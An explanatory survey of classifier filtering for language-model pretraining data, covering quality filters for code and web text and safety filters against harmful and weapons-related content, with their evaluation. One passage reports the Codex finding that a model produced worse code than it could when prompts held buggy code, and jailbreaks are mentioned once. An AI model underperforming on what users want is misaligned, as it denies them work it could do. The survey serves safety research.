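# Filtering Pretraining Data with Classifiers: From Code Quality to Safety, Alignment and Factual Reliability

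## What classifier filtering is and how it spread from code to ordinary text

Classifier filtering is a way to choose the text used to train a large language model. Developers train a small model, the classifier, to score every document in a collection for some property, then discard the documents whose scores fall on the wrong side of a threshold. The property can be usefulness for teaching, toxicity, knowledge about weapons, or anything else that someone can describe well enough to label examples. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, call the technique a cornerstone of many prominent datasets and list Llama 3, EuroLLM and SmolLM3 among the models whose developers relied on it.

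One of the best-known early successes of classifier filtering was with source code. In 2023, researchers at Microsoft used it to select instructive Python files, and a small model trained on them wrote better programs. Others have since applied the method to ordinary prose, and used it to screen for harmful content as well as quality. It is hard to say in general how much of the success with code carries over to these uses, partly because the method itself varies.

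### A corpus too large to read

A language model's training begins with pretraining, the longest stage, in which the model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a stretch of text and adjusts its internal weights to make the right answer more likely. The text used in this stage is called the pretraining corpus, and much of it usually comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of website snapshots that has been growing since 2007. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes FineWeb, an open corpus of 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, built from 96 of those snapshots.

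So developers look at samples and leave the rest to software. The older kind of software applies fixed rules. The original version of C4, a web corpus that Google researchers made from a 2019 snapshot, leaves out any page that contains a word from a blocklist of "bad words" or a curly bracket, which mostly appears in program code. Such rules take little compute but are imprecise. A blocklist removes pages that explain where a slur came from along with pages that use it as an insult.

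A classifier learns the distinction from examples. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical procedure. An embedding model, itself a small neural network, converts each document into a list of numbers (384 in the paper's experiments), and documents with similar content get similar lists. A simple statistical model then learns from labelled documents which lists go with which label, so that it can give any new document a score between 0 and 1. The developer scores the whole corpus and keeps the top-scoring fraction.

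The threshold, the score a document needs to be kept, matters as much as the classifier. Some developers fix the score, while others fix the share of documents to keep, as Messmer, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) did in *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection*, where one comparison kept 10 percent. Small changes in the threshold can greatly change how much text is left. *GneissWeb* (2025) reports that with an educational classifier that scores FineWeb's pages from 0 to 5, a threshold of 2 leaves 5.4 trillion tokens and a threshold of 3 leaves 1.3 trillion. With a strict threshold, a developer may run short of text and have to train on the same documents repeatedly.

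### Precision, recall and F1

Suppose a corpus holds 1,000 documents, and 50 of them contain instructions for making a weapon. A classifier flags 60 documents, of which 40 really do contain such instructions. Its precision, the share of flagged documents that meet the criterion, is 40 out of 60, or 67 percent. Its recall, the share of documents meeting the criterion that it flags, is 40 out of 50, or 80 percent. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two:

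F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.67 × 0.80 / (0.67 + 0.80) ≈ 0.73

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. A classifier that flagged all 1,000 documents would have perfect recall but a precision of 5 percent, and its F1 would be under 0.1. Accuracy would be a poor measure here, because a classifier that flagged none of the documents would classify 950 of them correctly.

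Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of the whole corpus that meets the criterion, which is 5 percent in the example. Suppose instead that only 5 documents in 1,000 contain the instructions, while the classifier's recall and rate of false alarms (20 among 950 harmless documents) stay the same. It now catches 4 of the 5 and wrongly flags about 21 others, so precision drops to 16 percent. Precision measured on a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless documents would not show this drop.

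The consequences of the two errors also depend on the filter's purpose. A quality filter keeps the documents it flags, so a miss loses one good page among billions, whereas a safety filter removes the documents it flags, so a miss leaves a dangerous page in the corpus. Someone building a safety filter may therefore accept poor precision for the sake of recall, and a respectable F1 score for one purpose is little evidence that a filter suits the other.

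### From a remark about code to a recipe for the web

Developers used quality classifiers on ordinary web text before the work on code. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) lists GPT-3, GLaM, PaLM and LLaMA among the models whose developers had done so. Those developers trained a classifier to distinguish a reference collection that they presumed to be good, such as Wikipedia and books, from other text. They kept the pages that resembled the reference, without having to define "good" in writing. The work on code added a written criterion and used a large language model to apply it.

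The idea of grading training code appears in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, a 2021 OpenAI paper about Codex, a GPT model trained further on Python files from GitHub. Chen, Tworek and colleagues tested Codex on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems they wrote by hand, and counted a solution as correct only if it passed the problem's unit tests. They found that when the prompt contained code with subtle bugs, Codex produced worse code than it was capable of. Telling it to write correct code helped only a little, and the gap grew with model size. They considered this an alignment failure because the model could have done what the user wanted but did not.

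In an appendix, Chen and colleagues suggest possible remedies for later work to explore. One is to curate the pretraining data more carefully and remove buggy or insecure code. Another is to keep the bad code but label all the data by quality, then condition the model on the "high quality" label when it is in use. They tested neither remedy. Their own filter used a few rules about line length, alphanumeric characters and files that looked machine-generated, and it cut the training set from 179 to 159 gigabytes.

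Two years later the Microsoft group built a learned filter for code, described in *Textbooks Are All You Need* (Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). They started with more than 35 million Python files and samples, some 35 billion tokens, and complained that much of it was useless for learning to code because it was configuration, boilerplate or fragments that made no sense without other files. They had GPT-4 rate about 100,000 of the samples, roughly one in 350, for their "educational value for a student whose goal is to learn basic coding concepts". To extend the ratings to the rest, they used CodeGen, an existing code model, to produce an embedding of each file, and trained a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) to predict GPT-4's rating from the embedding. This step is distillation of labels, in which a model that needs little compute learns to imitate the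 judgments of one that needs much more. The final filtered dataset contained about 6 billion tokens.

They then compared models of 350 million parameters trained with and without the filter. The model trained on unfiltered code levelled off at 12.19 percent on HumanEval, even after 96,000 training steps, while the one trained on filtered code scored 17.68 percent after 36,000. HumanEval has 164 problems, so the models solved 20 and 29 respectively. That is a modest margin, though the filtered model needed less than two fifths of the training steps. The test also suits the filter, because HumanEval consists of short self-contained functions, similar to the code that a filter for "basic coding concepts" would select. The paper became famous for the 50.6 percent scored by its finished model, phi-1, but that model was larger and also trained on synthetic textbooks and exercises, so its score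 can't be used to measure the filter's effect.

Within three months, the same group applied phi-1's filtering technique to ordinary text. In *Textbooks Are All You Need II*, Li, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) filtered RefinedWeb, a large web corpus, down to 88 billion tokens and added 7 billion tokens of filtered code. They trained a model of 1.3 billion parameters on this material alone and compared it with Falcon-rw-1.3B, a model of the same size trained on the full RefinedWeb data. The filtered model used about 15 percent of that dataset. It scored 30.9 percent against 25.9 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across dozens of academic subjects, and 32.9 against 28.2 on the harder half of ARC, a set of grade-school science questions. The two models were level on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning. The technique evidently worked on English as well as Python, though filtering may not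 explain all of the improvement, because code supplied about a fifth of the filtered model's training tokens.

### FineWeb-Edu

FineWeb-Edu was an open, fully documented use of classifier filtering on web pages. Penedo and colleagues at Hugging Face noted that the makers of Llama 3 and Phi-3 had already used such classifiers on private data, but that nobody had publicly examined the effect at scale. They had Llama-3-70B-Instruct score 460,000 random FineWeb pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, using a written rubric that adds up points. A page earns the first point for including some basic information on educational topics, even if it also contains advertisements, the third for coherent text that introduces key concepts from school curricula, and the fifth for being perfectly suited to teaching at primary or grade school. They chose the school level to keep the labelling model from favouring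 abstracts of technical papers.

The classifier was a linear regression on top of a frozen embedding model. It was trained on 410,000 of the labelled pages and evaluated on the remaining 50,000. With a threshold of 3, its F1 score was 82 percent. This score was computed against Llama 3's labels, so it measures how well the classifier imitates Llama 3, not whether a human teacher would agree with either model. Scoring all of FineWeb took 6,000 H100 GPU hours, and filtering by score reduced the dataset from 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion.

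Penedo and colleagues then trained models of 1.71 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens from each corpus. Filtering for educational content raised the MMLU score from 33 to 37 percent (random guessing scores 25) and the ARC score from 46 to 57 percent. With the filtered corpus, a model also needed less data, reaching 33.6 percent on MMLU after only 38 billion tokens. A minimum score of 3 gave the best balance between tests of knowledge and reasoning and other benchmarks, such as HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most likely continuation of an everyday scene.

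These 2024 results came from small models, and later work qualifies them. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) compared FineWeb-Edu with RefinedWeb on language-inference tasks, which ask whether one sentence follows from another. A model with 240 million parameters scored 5.0 points higher when trained on FineWeb-Edu, but a model with one billion scored 4.4 points lower. FineWeb-Edu is still in use, and *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a new model whose developers took educational text from it. Messmer and colleagues applied classifier filtering to 20 languages, using example texts instead of a rubric, and matched the MMLU score of their unfiltered baseline with as little as 15 percent of the training tokens.

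It is not entirely clear what the educational score measures. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had a language model rewrite 100,000 FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to change only the presentation and keep the information. The average educational score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and 6 or 7 percent of the pages went from rejected to accepted. They concede that automatic rewriting is never perfectly faithful, but a shift of that size suggests that the classifier responds to style as well as content. The labels are partly at fault. When three people scored each of 100 pages by the same rubric, their scores averaged 0.77 points below the language model's labels. These were the pages whose classifier scores had changed most after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary pages.

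By 2025 researchers were using almost the same recipe to identify harmful text. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took the same sample of FineWeb pages used for the educational classifier and had it relabelled under a 0 to 5 rubric for harm. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) describes a similar classifier, for which a prompted language model labelled 3 million web pages and smaller models were trained on a balanced selection of about 258,000.

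### Three things that "transfer" can mean

Given this history, the claim that code classifiers can filter text for safety can mean at least three different things, and evidence for one may not support another.

The most literal reading is that the trained code scorer itself works on prose, so that one could run phi-1's random forest on web pages and discard those that score badly. There is little reason to expect this to work for filtering harmful text. The forest learned from embeddings of Python files and from labels about teaching beginners to program, and those labels contained no information about harm. Even among Python files, a tidy, well-commented tutorial on writing a keylogger would probably score well. One could test the scorer by running it on prose that people have labelled for harm and reporting precision and recall, but none of the papers in this history reports such a test.

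To filter for a new criterion, a developer writes a rubric, has a large model apply it to a sample, trains a small model on the resulting labels, and chooses a threshold. This recipe has already spread from Python files to web pages and from educational value to harm, which is encouraging evidence that it could plausibly work with other labels. But a safety filter works only if the small model reproduces the large model's labels, those labels match what people mean by harmful, and a model trained on the remaining text is safer. A high F1 score on held-out labels supports only the first of these. FineWeb-Edu has training results for educational value, but they do not carry over to harm, because a model may still be able or inclined to do harmful things after most of the harmful pages are removed from its corpus. Only training experiments on the new criterion can settle whether filtering makes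 the model safer.

On the third reading, filtering for quality also improves safety, so no new labels are needed. This is more plausible for code than for prose. A security hole makes a program worse, and the Codex appendix mentions buggy and insecure code together. But a clear, accurate and well-organised account of how to culture a pathogen is good expository writing, so a quality filter would not remove it.

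Early evidence went against the by-product theory. Longpre and colleagues trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters on differently filtered corpora, scoring text quality with the classifier used for PaLM and GLaM. Removing low-quality text improved performance on most tasks but also made the models generate more toxic text. Documents with high toxicity scores had higher text quality than those with low scores, partly because books contain high-quality text but were also the most toxic domain by the automatic measure. The classifier was of the older kind, which compares pages with a reference collection, so one that scores educational value might behave differently. Toxicity here means insults, profanity and similar language, which is only one kind of harm. Li and colleagues did report fewer toxic completions from phi-1.5 than from two larger models, but that version was trained almost entirely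 on synthetic text, and they credited the absence of web data.

Penedo and colleagues compared models trained on FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu by their perplexity on many kinds of text, where lower perplexity means better prediction. The FineWeb-Edu model's perplexity was 14 to 32 percent higher on all nine "manosphere" sources in the test, which are forums known for hostility to women. It also more than doubled on tweets in African American English, from 247 to 575, and nearly doubled on tweets in the test's "white" category, from 99 to 192. The educational filter seems to have moved the corpus away from informal writing in general, hateful or not, so the manosphere result alone is not clear evidence of a safety benefit. Nait Saada and colleagues similarly concluded from experiments with reference-based filters that the "quality" such filters select is closer to similarity of style or domain.

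Filtering for educational text may even increase a model's dangerous knowledge. It improved the model's predictions of scientific papers and lowered its perplexity on Wikipedia's biology articles from 12.7 to 10.2. Lower perplexity doesn't prove that the model gained hazardous skills, but a developer who wants a model to know less about pathogens would be unlikely to choose a filter that raises the share of biology in the corpus.

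## How a filter for a new criterion is built

To filter for a new criterion, a developer has to define it, label a sample of documents, train a scorer that needs little enough compute to run on the whole corpus, choose a threshold, and decide what to do with the text that crosses it. The safety classifier that Maini and colleagues built for SafeLM, their family of 1.7-billion-parameter language models, is a good example of these steps because they published the rubric, the prompts and the error counts.

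### Writing the definition

The SafeLM rubric scores a text from 0 to 5. A text that suits every audience gets a 0. Mild profanity gets a 1, casual legal or financial advice without a disclaimer a 2, stereotypes about a social group a 3, slurs or extremist beliefs a 4, and content such as violent threats or instructions for illegal acts a 5. The text receives the highest score that applies to any part of it, whereas FineWeb-Edu's rubric adds up points. Using the highest score seems right for harm, since one paragraph on building a bomb makes a page dangerous however innocent the rest is. The labelling model must also give a short reason for each score, which Maini and colleagues found improved the scoring.

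A single scale for all harm is convenient, but risky investment advice and a racial slur can both score 4, and a developer who has only the number can't separate them afterwards. Developers worried about one danger write narrower definitions. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) describe work at Anthropic on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They wrote a "constitution", a document setting out what counts as harmful. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) targeted the biology underlying WMDP-Bio, a public set of exam questions that experts wrote as a harmless proxy for knowledge useful in making bioweapons.

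A narrow definition also has to state what the filter should leave alone. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They tried to remove medical knowledge, the forget domain, while preserving biology, which was part of the retain domain. They point out that even a perfect classifier of medical text would be identifying a proxy, because the real target is text that makes a model better at medicine, and some of that text may not look medical.

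Developers can automatically check criteria like the correctness of code, but harm has no equivalent test. A parser shows whether a file is valid Python, and running the program against tests shows whether it does its job. Gunasekar and colleagues didn't use such checks in the phi-1 filter, but a developer who doubts a code classifier can use them to test its scores. A description of what a nerve agent does to the body could come from a first-aid manual or from a threat, and the difference lies in the context and the writer's intent. Parsing and testing don't identify harmful code either, because a working keylogger parses, runs and passes its tests.

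People disagree about harm too, so a classifier has no single right answer to learn. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), two linguistics students judged whether each of 500 Common Crawl sentences should be removed. They agreed on 85 percent, but most sentences were easy to keep, and their agreement beyond chance was only moderate, with a kappa of 0.46 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They would have kept 88.5 percent of the sentences that automated filters flagged, including a film review that mentions a drag queen. That figure doesn't describe the web at large, because the sample deliberately included many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed.

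### Labelling a sample

Prompting a large model to apply the rubric to every document is too expensive because a corpus has billions of them, as Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues (2026) explain in *TBDFILTERING*. Developers usually distill the large model's labels instead, as Gunasekar and colleagues did for code. Busa-Fekete and colleagues call this student-teacher filtering.

For SafeLM, the teacher was GPT-4o-mini, and the pages came from the sample used for FineWeb-Edu's classifier. Maini and colleagues report 10,000 labelled training examples in their abstract, but an appendix lists 30,000 FineWeb pages and another 9,000 toxic texts from the forum 4chan and two public datasets of toxic language. They added the toxic texts because ordinary pages contain so few harmful examples. Of about 3,000 pages held out for testing, 2,548 received a score of 0 from GPT-4o-mini and only 38 received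 a 5. Adding 4chan posts carries a risk, because they differ from web pages in much more than harmfulness, and a classifier may learn to recognise their slang instead.

Once a pipeline exists, adding another criterion takes little extra work. *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026), which describes the compact Hindi model LilMoo, used a 32-billion-parameter model to score 320,000 documents for both educational usefulness and toxicity, then trained small classifiers on the labels.

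For specialised knowledge, developers may want experts to choose the examples. O'Brien and colleagues started with 24,453 papers that the WMDP team had collected as sources of dangerous knowledge, and 66,360 papers on general biology. Nearly all were scientific papers, but the same facts can also appear on the web in lectures or news stories. They therefore used one language model to rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles, and another to label about 75,000 web pages. The final training set had 198,184 documents, about a third of which were dangerous.

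Chen and colleagues at Anthropic had no labelled documents to test their classifiers on, so they generated some. The harmless texts are Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to ordinary chemistry and biology questions, and the harmful ones are answers to WMDP questions from a "helpful-only" version of the same model. This method is quick, and nobody has to search the web for weapons instructions. But every test document is then a model's answer to an exam question, unlike the documents in a web crawl.

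Human labels are expensive, so it makes sense to reserve them for hard cases. *Paved with True Intents* (2026), which worked on users' prompts rather than web pages, trained three small classifiers and sent a prompt to human labellers only if the average predicted probability of harm fell between 0.35 and 0.65. This method finds examples the classifiers are unsure about but misses those they confidently get wrong.

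Rathi and Radford tested how much wrong labels matter by randomly flipping some of their best classifier's decisions before filtering. That classifier already disagreed with the reference labels about 11 percent of the time, and even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. They also tested whether a larger model could outperform a weak teacher, by training a classifier of whole documents on labels from a much smaller one. The larger classifier did consistently worse than its teacher. So, at least for document filters, developers shouldn't rely on distillation to correct bad labels.

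### Families of scorer

The simplest scorer is a blocklist. It takes almost no compute to run, and how well it works depends on whether the subject has its own vocabulary. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model extract technical terms from the dangerous papers and kept 6,178 of the terms. They treated any document with at least two of these terms as suspect, which caught 98 percent of the dangerous documents in their tests. By contrast, a profanity checker that Maini and colleagues tried caught 3 percent of the pages that GPT-4o-mini had scored 1 or higher, because most of what their rubric covers can appear without swear words.

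FastText uses the least compute of the learned scorers. Chen and colleagues estimate that it needs orders of magnitude less than even a small language model. It assigns a short list of numbers to each word and each pair of neighbouring words, averages these over the document, and feeds the average to a simple classifier. However, it uses almost no context. The pair "computer virus" can indicate that a page isn't about disease, but FastText can't connect a slur in one paragraph with the condemnation of that slur in the next.

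FineWeb-Edu's classifier combines an embedding model, which reads whole passages, with a classification head, a small layer that turns each embedding into a score. Developers can store the embeddings and train a new head for each new criterion with little compute. However, a general-purpose embedding may not record the distinction a criterion depends on, and no head can recover it. Many embedding models also take only short inputs. The gte-base model used for SafeLM, with 137 million parameters, was limited to 512 tokens, so Maini and colleagues split each page into chunks and used the highest score. This gives long pages more chances to be flagged by mistake.

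A filter can also use embeddings without a trained head. Busa-Fekete and colleagues group documents with similar embeddings into clusters, arrange the clusters in a tree, and have a large model judge a random sample from each. They keep the whole cluster if nearly all of the sample is good and discard it if nearly all is bad. Otherwise they split the cluster and sample again. This needs few judgments when clusters are nearly pure. They designed the method to filter for quality, and it might work less well for harm, because a recipe for a toxin could easily share a cluster with a hundred harmless pages about the same toxin.

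Fine-tuning an encoder adjusts all of the model's weights to the new task, not just the head's. An encoder reads a passage in both directions at once and produces a representation of it rather than a continuation. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned ModernBERT-large, which has 395 million parameters and takes up to 8,192 tokens. Maini and colleagues also fine-tuned their embedding models. They weighted errors on unsafe pages more heavily during training, by a factor of 100 for the larger models, because a classifier could otherwise do well by calling everything safe. A fine-tuned encoder can learn accidental features of the training set, which is why Rathi and Radford left their underlying models frozen.

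A larger model isn't always a better classifier. When Rathi and Radford tested models at marking individual tokens as medical or not, ModernBERT-large got an F1 score of 0.794, while a smaller encoder with 65 million parameters, which they had trained from scratch on FineWeb-Edu, got 0.808. A purpose-built pair of models with 224 million parameters each, one reading forwards and the other backwards, reached 0.856. Rathi and Radford suspect that training on text related to the task gave the small models more useful representations.

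A prompted large model needs only a rubric, with no further training, and can in principle weigh context as a person would. This approach did best in Anthropic's tests, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored an F1 of 0.96 against 0.94 for a much smaller fine-tuned model, but running it over the whole corpus would have cost too much. Cheaper prompted models can be erratic. Maini and colleagues found that small Llama models broke the required output format about a quarter of the time and often rated harmless text as dangerous. One gave a score of 4 to an article about a student's robotic sunglasses, citing "suggestion of self-harm and potential radiation exposure".

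The last family compares how well two models predict a document. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of a base model on harmful documents and called it a canary. If L is a model's loss, its average prediction error per token, the score of a document x is in essence

score(x) = L_base(x) − L_canary(x)

A high score means that training on harmful text made x much easier to predict, so x probably resembles that text. The subtraction keeps documents that any model predicts easily, such as boilerplate notices, from scoring high. Training the canary takes a collection of harmful text but no harmless examples. The score measures similarity to that collection, which can include similarity of style. Anthropic's version also required running two large models on every document, which made it one of the most compute-intensive options.

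### Combining scorers

Maini and colleagues scored pages for SafeLM with both the fine-tuned gte-base model and Qwen 2.5-7B, a language model with about fifty times as many parameters. They prompted Qwen with the rubric that GPT-4o-mini had used. Each page received the higher of the two scores, so a harmful page went undetected only if both models missed it.

On the held-out pages, the embedding model found 77 percent of those that GPT-4o-mini had scored 1 or higher, Qwen found 89 percent, and the two together found 95 percent. The combination also produced more false alarms, flagging 671 of the 2,548 safe pages, more than a quarter, compared with 191 for the embedding model alone. GPT-4o-mini had rated only about two in five of the pages flagged by the combination as even minimally unsafe. Maini and colleagues accepted the false alarms because they wanted to keep harmful text out of the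 safe part of their corpus.

Taking the higher score does not save compute, because both models must process every document. A cascade saves compute by running a lightweight first stage on every document and sending only those it flags to a more compute-intensive stage for the final decision. In O'Brien and colleagues' cascade, the blocklist flagged 8.4 percent of the pretraining documents, and the fine-tuned encoder had to process only those.

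A cascade removes a document only if every stage flags it, so later stages can't catch harmful documents that the first stage misses. If the first stage catches 98 percent of harmful documents and the second catches 90 percent of those it receives, the cascade catches 88 percent. The first stage should therefore have very high recall, while its precision mainly affects how much computation the later stages need. O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist has 98 percent recall and a precision of 44 to 58 percent, depending on the test set. More than a third of the test documents were dangerous, so precision is probably much lower on ordinary web pages, where dangerous documents are rarer. The encoder gave a score of 0.5 or more to only about one in nine of the pretraining documents that the blocklist had flagged.

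The whole cascade used 0.83 percent as much computation as training the language model. At this scale, generating the rewritten example documents took about half of that computation, and running the encoder over the corpus took less than a third.

A more capable second stage doesn't always improve a filter. Chen and colleagues tried following their fine-tuned classifier with a prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had the better F1 score. A model trained on the text that passed both stages did slightly better on weapons questions than a model trained on unfiltered text, whereas filtering with the fine-tuned classifier alone had lowered performance, as intended. The higher F1 score therefore didn't indicate the better filter. Chen and colleagues suggest that real web pages differ too much from the synthetic documents in their test, and that a prompt may not capture a nuanced definition of harm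 as well as labelled examples do.

### Choosing the threshold

Suppose a corpus has a million documents, 1,000 of them harmful. A classifier catches 90 percent of the harmful documents and wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless ones. It removes 900 harmful documents and 9,990 harmless ones, so its precision is 900 out of 10,890, or about 8 percent. The other 100 harmful documents stay in the corpus. If the classifier flags only 0.1 percent of the harmless documents, it removes 999 of them and precision rises to 47 percent, but the same 100 harmful documents remain. The last row of the table shows what might happen if the developer lowered the threshold to catch nearly all the harmful documents.

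| Recall | Harmless documents flagged | Harmful removed | Harmless removed | Precision | Harmful left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% | 100 |
| 90% | 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 47% | 100 |
| 99% | 10% | 990 | 99,900 | 1% | 10 |

On a balanced test of 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless documents, the classifier in the first row would flag 900 of the harmful ones and 10 of the harmless ones, for a precision of 99 percent and an F1 of 0.94. On the million-document corpus, its F1 is 0.15. Something similar seems to have happened at the top of the SafeLM scale, where severe pages are very rare. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) audited the released version, which is a single embedding model, and confirmed only about 3 percent of the documents scored 5.

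A filter with low precision may still discard little harmless text. The one in the first row discards 1 percent, which a developer with trillions of tokens would hardly miss if the losses were random. But false positives cluster near the subject being filtered. O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist includes "inactivated vaccine", "microcephaly" and "bioinformatics", so if a filter used the list alone, a large share of the harmless documents it removed would be about medicine and biology. To limit this loss in one of their training mixtures, they replaced removed documents with others that the blocklist had flagged but the encoder had cleared.

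Developers choose the threshold in several ways. Rathi and Radford used the score that gave the highest F1 on held-out pages from the corpus they were filtering, because a balanced test set would have distorted the choice. Much stricter filters lowered general performance somewhat, but in large enough models they removed more medical ability for a given loss of other abilities. O'Brien and colleagues set their encoder's threshold at 0.0105, which removed about 5 percent of the documents in the annealing stage, compared with 2 percent at a threshold of 0.5. Annealing is the last part of pretraining, when developers give selected high-quality text more weight. Chen and colleagues trained models at several thresholds and settled on 0.939. These thresholds aren't comparable, since each classifier has its own scale. A score of 0.5 also doesn't mean that half of the documents with that score are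 harmful.

### What to do with flagged text

Deletion is the simplest choice and the only one that keeps a document out of training. It also discards whatever was useful in the document and leaves less training data. To make up for the lost data, Chen and colleagues filtered a larger pool to end up with the same number of documents, while O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on some of the remaining text twice.

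Masking works on parts of a document. The flagged tokens drop out of the total prediction error that training reduces:

L = −Σ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the token at position t, p is the probability the model assigned to it, and mₜ is 0 for a flagged token and 1 for any other. The model still processes flagged tokens as context for what follows, but it is not trained to produce them. It might still learn something from that context, so Rathi and Radford also tried replacing each flagged token with a blank placeholder, which hides the content but makes the surrounding sentence harder to follow. Both versions need a scorer that labels individual tokens, and these labels are harder to obtain than labels for whole pages.

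Rewriting is meant to keep a page's information but change how it is presented. Maini and colleagues had Llama 3.1-8B turn pages with scores from 1 to 3 into podcasts, textbook chapters, conversations and other formats suited to schoolchildren, with an explanation next to every sensitive idea. A captioned postcard of a 1920 lynching in Minnesota became a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child. Their early prompts produced text so sanitised that it left out important details. They used pages that scored 4 or 5 as source material for dialogues in which an assistant declines a harmful request and explains why.

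Rewriting flagged pages instead of removing them reduces the harm from false alarms, which helps to explain why Maini and colleagues could accept so many. A harmless page that the classifier flags stays in the dataset with some unnecessary warnings added. But rewriting suits offensive text better than dangerous knowledge, because a faithful rewrite of a page on how to culture a pathogen still explains how to do it.

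In tagging, the developer leaves the text as it is and adds a warning. For SafeLM, Maini and colleagues inserted a special marker at about 5 percent of positions, chosen at random, in unsafe passages only. The model learned to predict the marker near harmful content. During generation, the software can look one step ahead and discard the half of the candidate continuations most likely to lead to the marker. This resembles the quality labels suggested in the Codex appendix. The drawback is that the model still learns the harmful material. Chen and colleagues make this objection to a closely related method, warning that users might extract the knowledge with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

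The most aggressive option is to train the model against the flagged text. *DETER* (2026) describes a method, tested on medical knowledge, that removes the target domain from ordinary pretraining and uses some of the removed text for updates that push the model away from predicting it. The filter removed 20 percent of the corpus, but the researchers drew the text for these suppression updates only from the highest-scoring 5 percent. A stricter threshold makes sense for suppression because training against a harmless document flagged by mistake would teach the model to do badly on it, while deleting the document only leaves it out of training.

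## Tests of classifiers, audits of corpora and developers' reports

Many evaluations of filters check only the labels, which a developer can do without training a language model. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), changing pretraining data can be a powerful way to control what models are able and inclined to do, but experiments with such changes can be expensive, error-prone and slow to give feedback.

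Checking a classifier's labels is a more reliable way to find a bad filter than to confirm a good one. If the classifier misses half of the documents it was built to find, that half will reach the model. But a high score guarantees little, as Anthropic's two-stage filter showed.

### A test that separates discussion from promotion

A page that helps people who are considering suicide may use much the same words as one that encourages them. Mendu, Yenala and colleagues at Microsoft designed the classifier in *Towards Safer Pretraining* around this difference. They call a page "topical" if it discusses a harmful subject neutrally, as a news report on a riot does, "toxic" if it promotes the harm or gives instructions for it, and "safe" otherwise. The labels cover five types of harm: hate and violence, ideological harm (which includes misinformation and conspiracy theories), sexual content, illegal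 activities, and self-inflicted harm such as extreme dieting. A filter should then remove the toxic pages and keep the topical ones.

Because the distinction depends on intent, it is a poor way to identify dangerous knowledge. Mendu and colleagues classify as topical any tutorials on ethical hacking (breaking into systems with their owners' permission). The same techniques work without permission, so a developer who wanted a model to know less about hacking would need a different rubric.

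The Microsoft group built TTP-Eval, a set of 491 web pages, to test their labels. They had GPT-4 Omni search a million random Common Crawl pages for any even remotely connected to the five harms, and it picked out about 50,000. They drew a sample from these that was spread across topics and added some unrelated pages. Two in-house experts, each with more than five years' experience assessing such content, labelled every page independently. Their agreement was 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. This is well above the agreement between the two students in Stranisci and colleagues' study, although the statistics and tasks differ.

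The screening step may inflate measured recall, because a toxic page that GPT-4 Omni missed among the million had almost no chance of entering the test set. Mendu and colleagues checked the screening prompt on about 200 pages they had found through search engines, and it caught all of them. But a page that turns up in a search for a harmful topic is probably easier to recognise than a toxic passage halfway down a long forum thread.

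They then wrote a more careful prompt, TTP ("topical and toxic prompt"), and used it with GPT-4 Omni to label training data for HarmFormer. This 149-million-parameter classifier processes up to 1,024 tokens of a page and labels the page safe, topical or toxic for each type of harm. The table below compares TTP's labels with the experts' on TTP-Eval, and HarmFormer's labels with TTP's on a separate set of about 14,000 pages. All figures are for toxic pages.

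| Type of harm | Toxic pages in TTP-Eval | TTP against experts: precision | TTP against experts: recall | HarmFormer against TTP: precision | HarmFormer against TTP: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | 43 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Ideological harm | 50 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Sexual content | 41 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Illegal activities | 21 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
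| Self-inflicted harm | 12 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Any toxic content | | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

HarmFormer's overall F1 score is 0.85, but it misses more than half of the pages that TTP labels toxic for hate or violence. The overall score is higher than most of the scores for individual types of harm, probably because a page counts as correctly flagged even if the classifier assigns it the wrong type. A developer who cares mainly about extremist material would learn little from the overall score.

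Many of the errors involve what Mendu and colleagues call reporting pages, which describe a hateful statement or an attack without endorsing it. The topical class exists largely to protect such pages, but they account for most of HarmFormer's false positives. TTP also misclassifies them, so HarmFormer was trained on labels that were already wrong.

The figures for HarmFormer don't measure how well it agrees with people. TTP flags 61 percent of the pages that the experts call toxic for hate or violence, and HarmFormer flags 44 percent of the pages that TTP flags. If HarmFormer flagged only pages that TTP also flags, it would find about 27 percent (0.61 × 0.44) of the pages that the experts call toxic. The real figure may be higher, because HarmFormer could flag some pages that TTP misses, and the two test sets differ.

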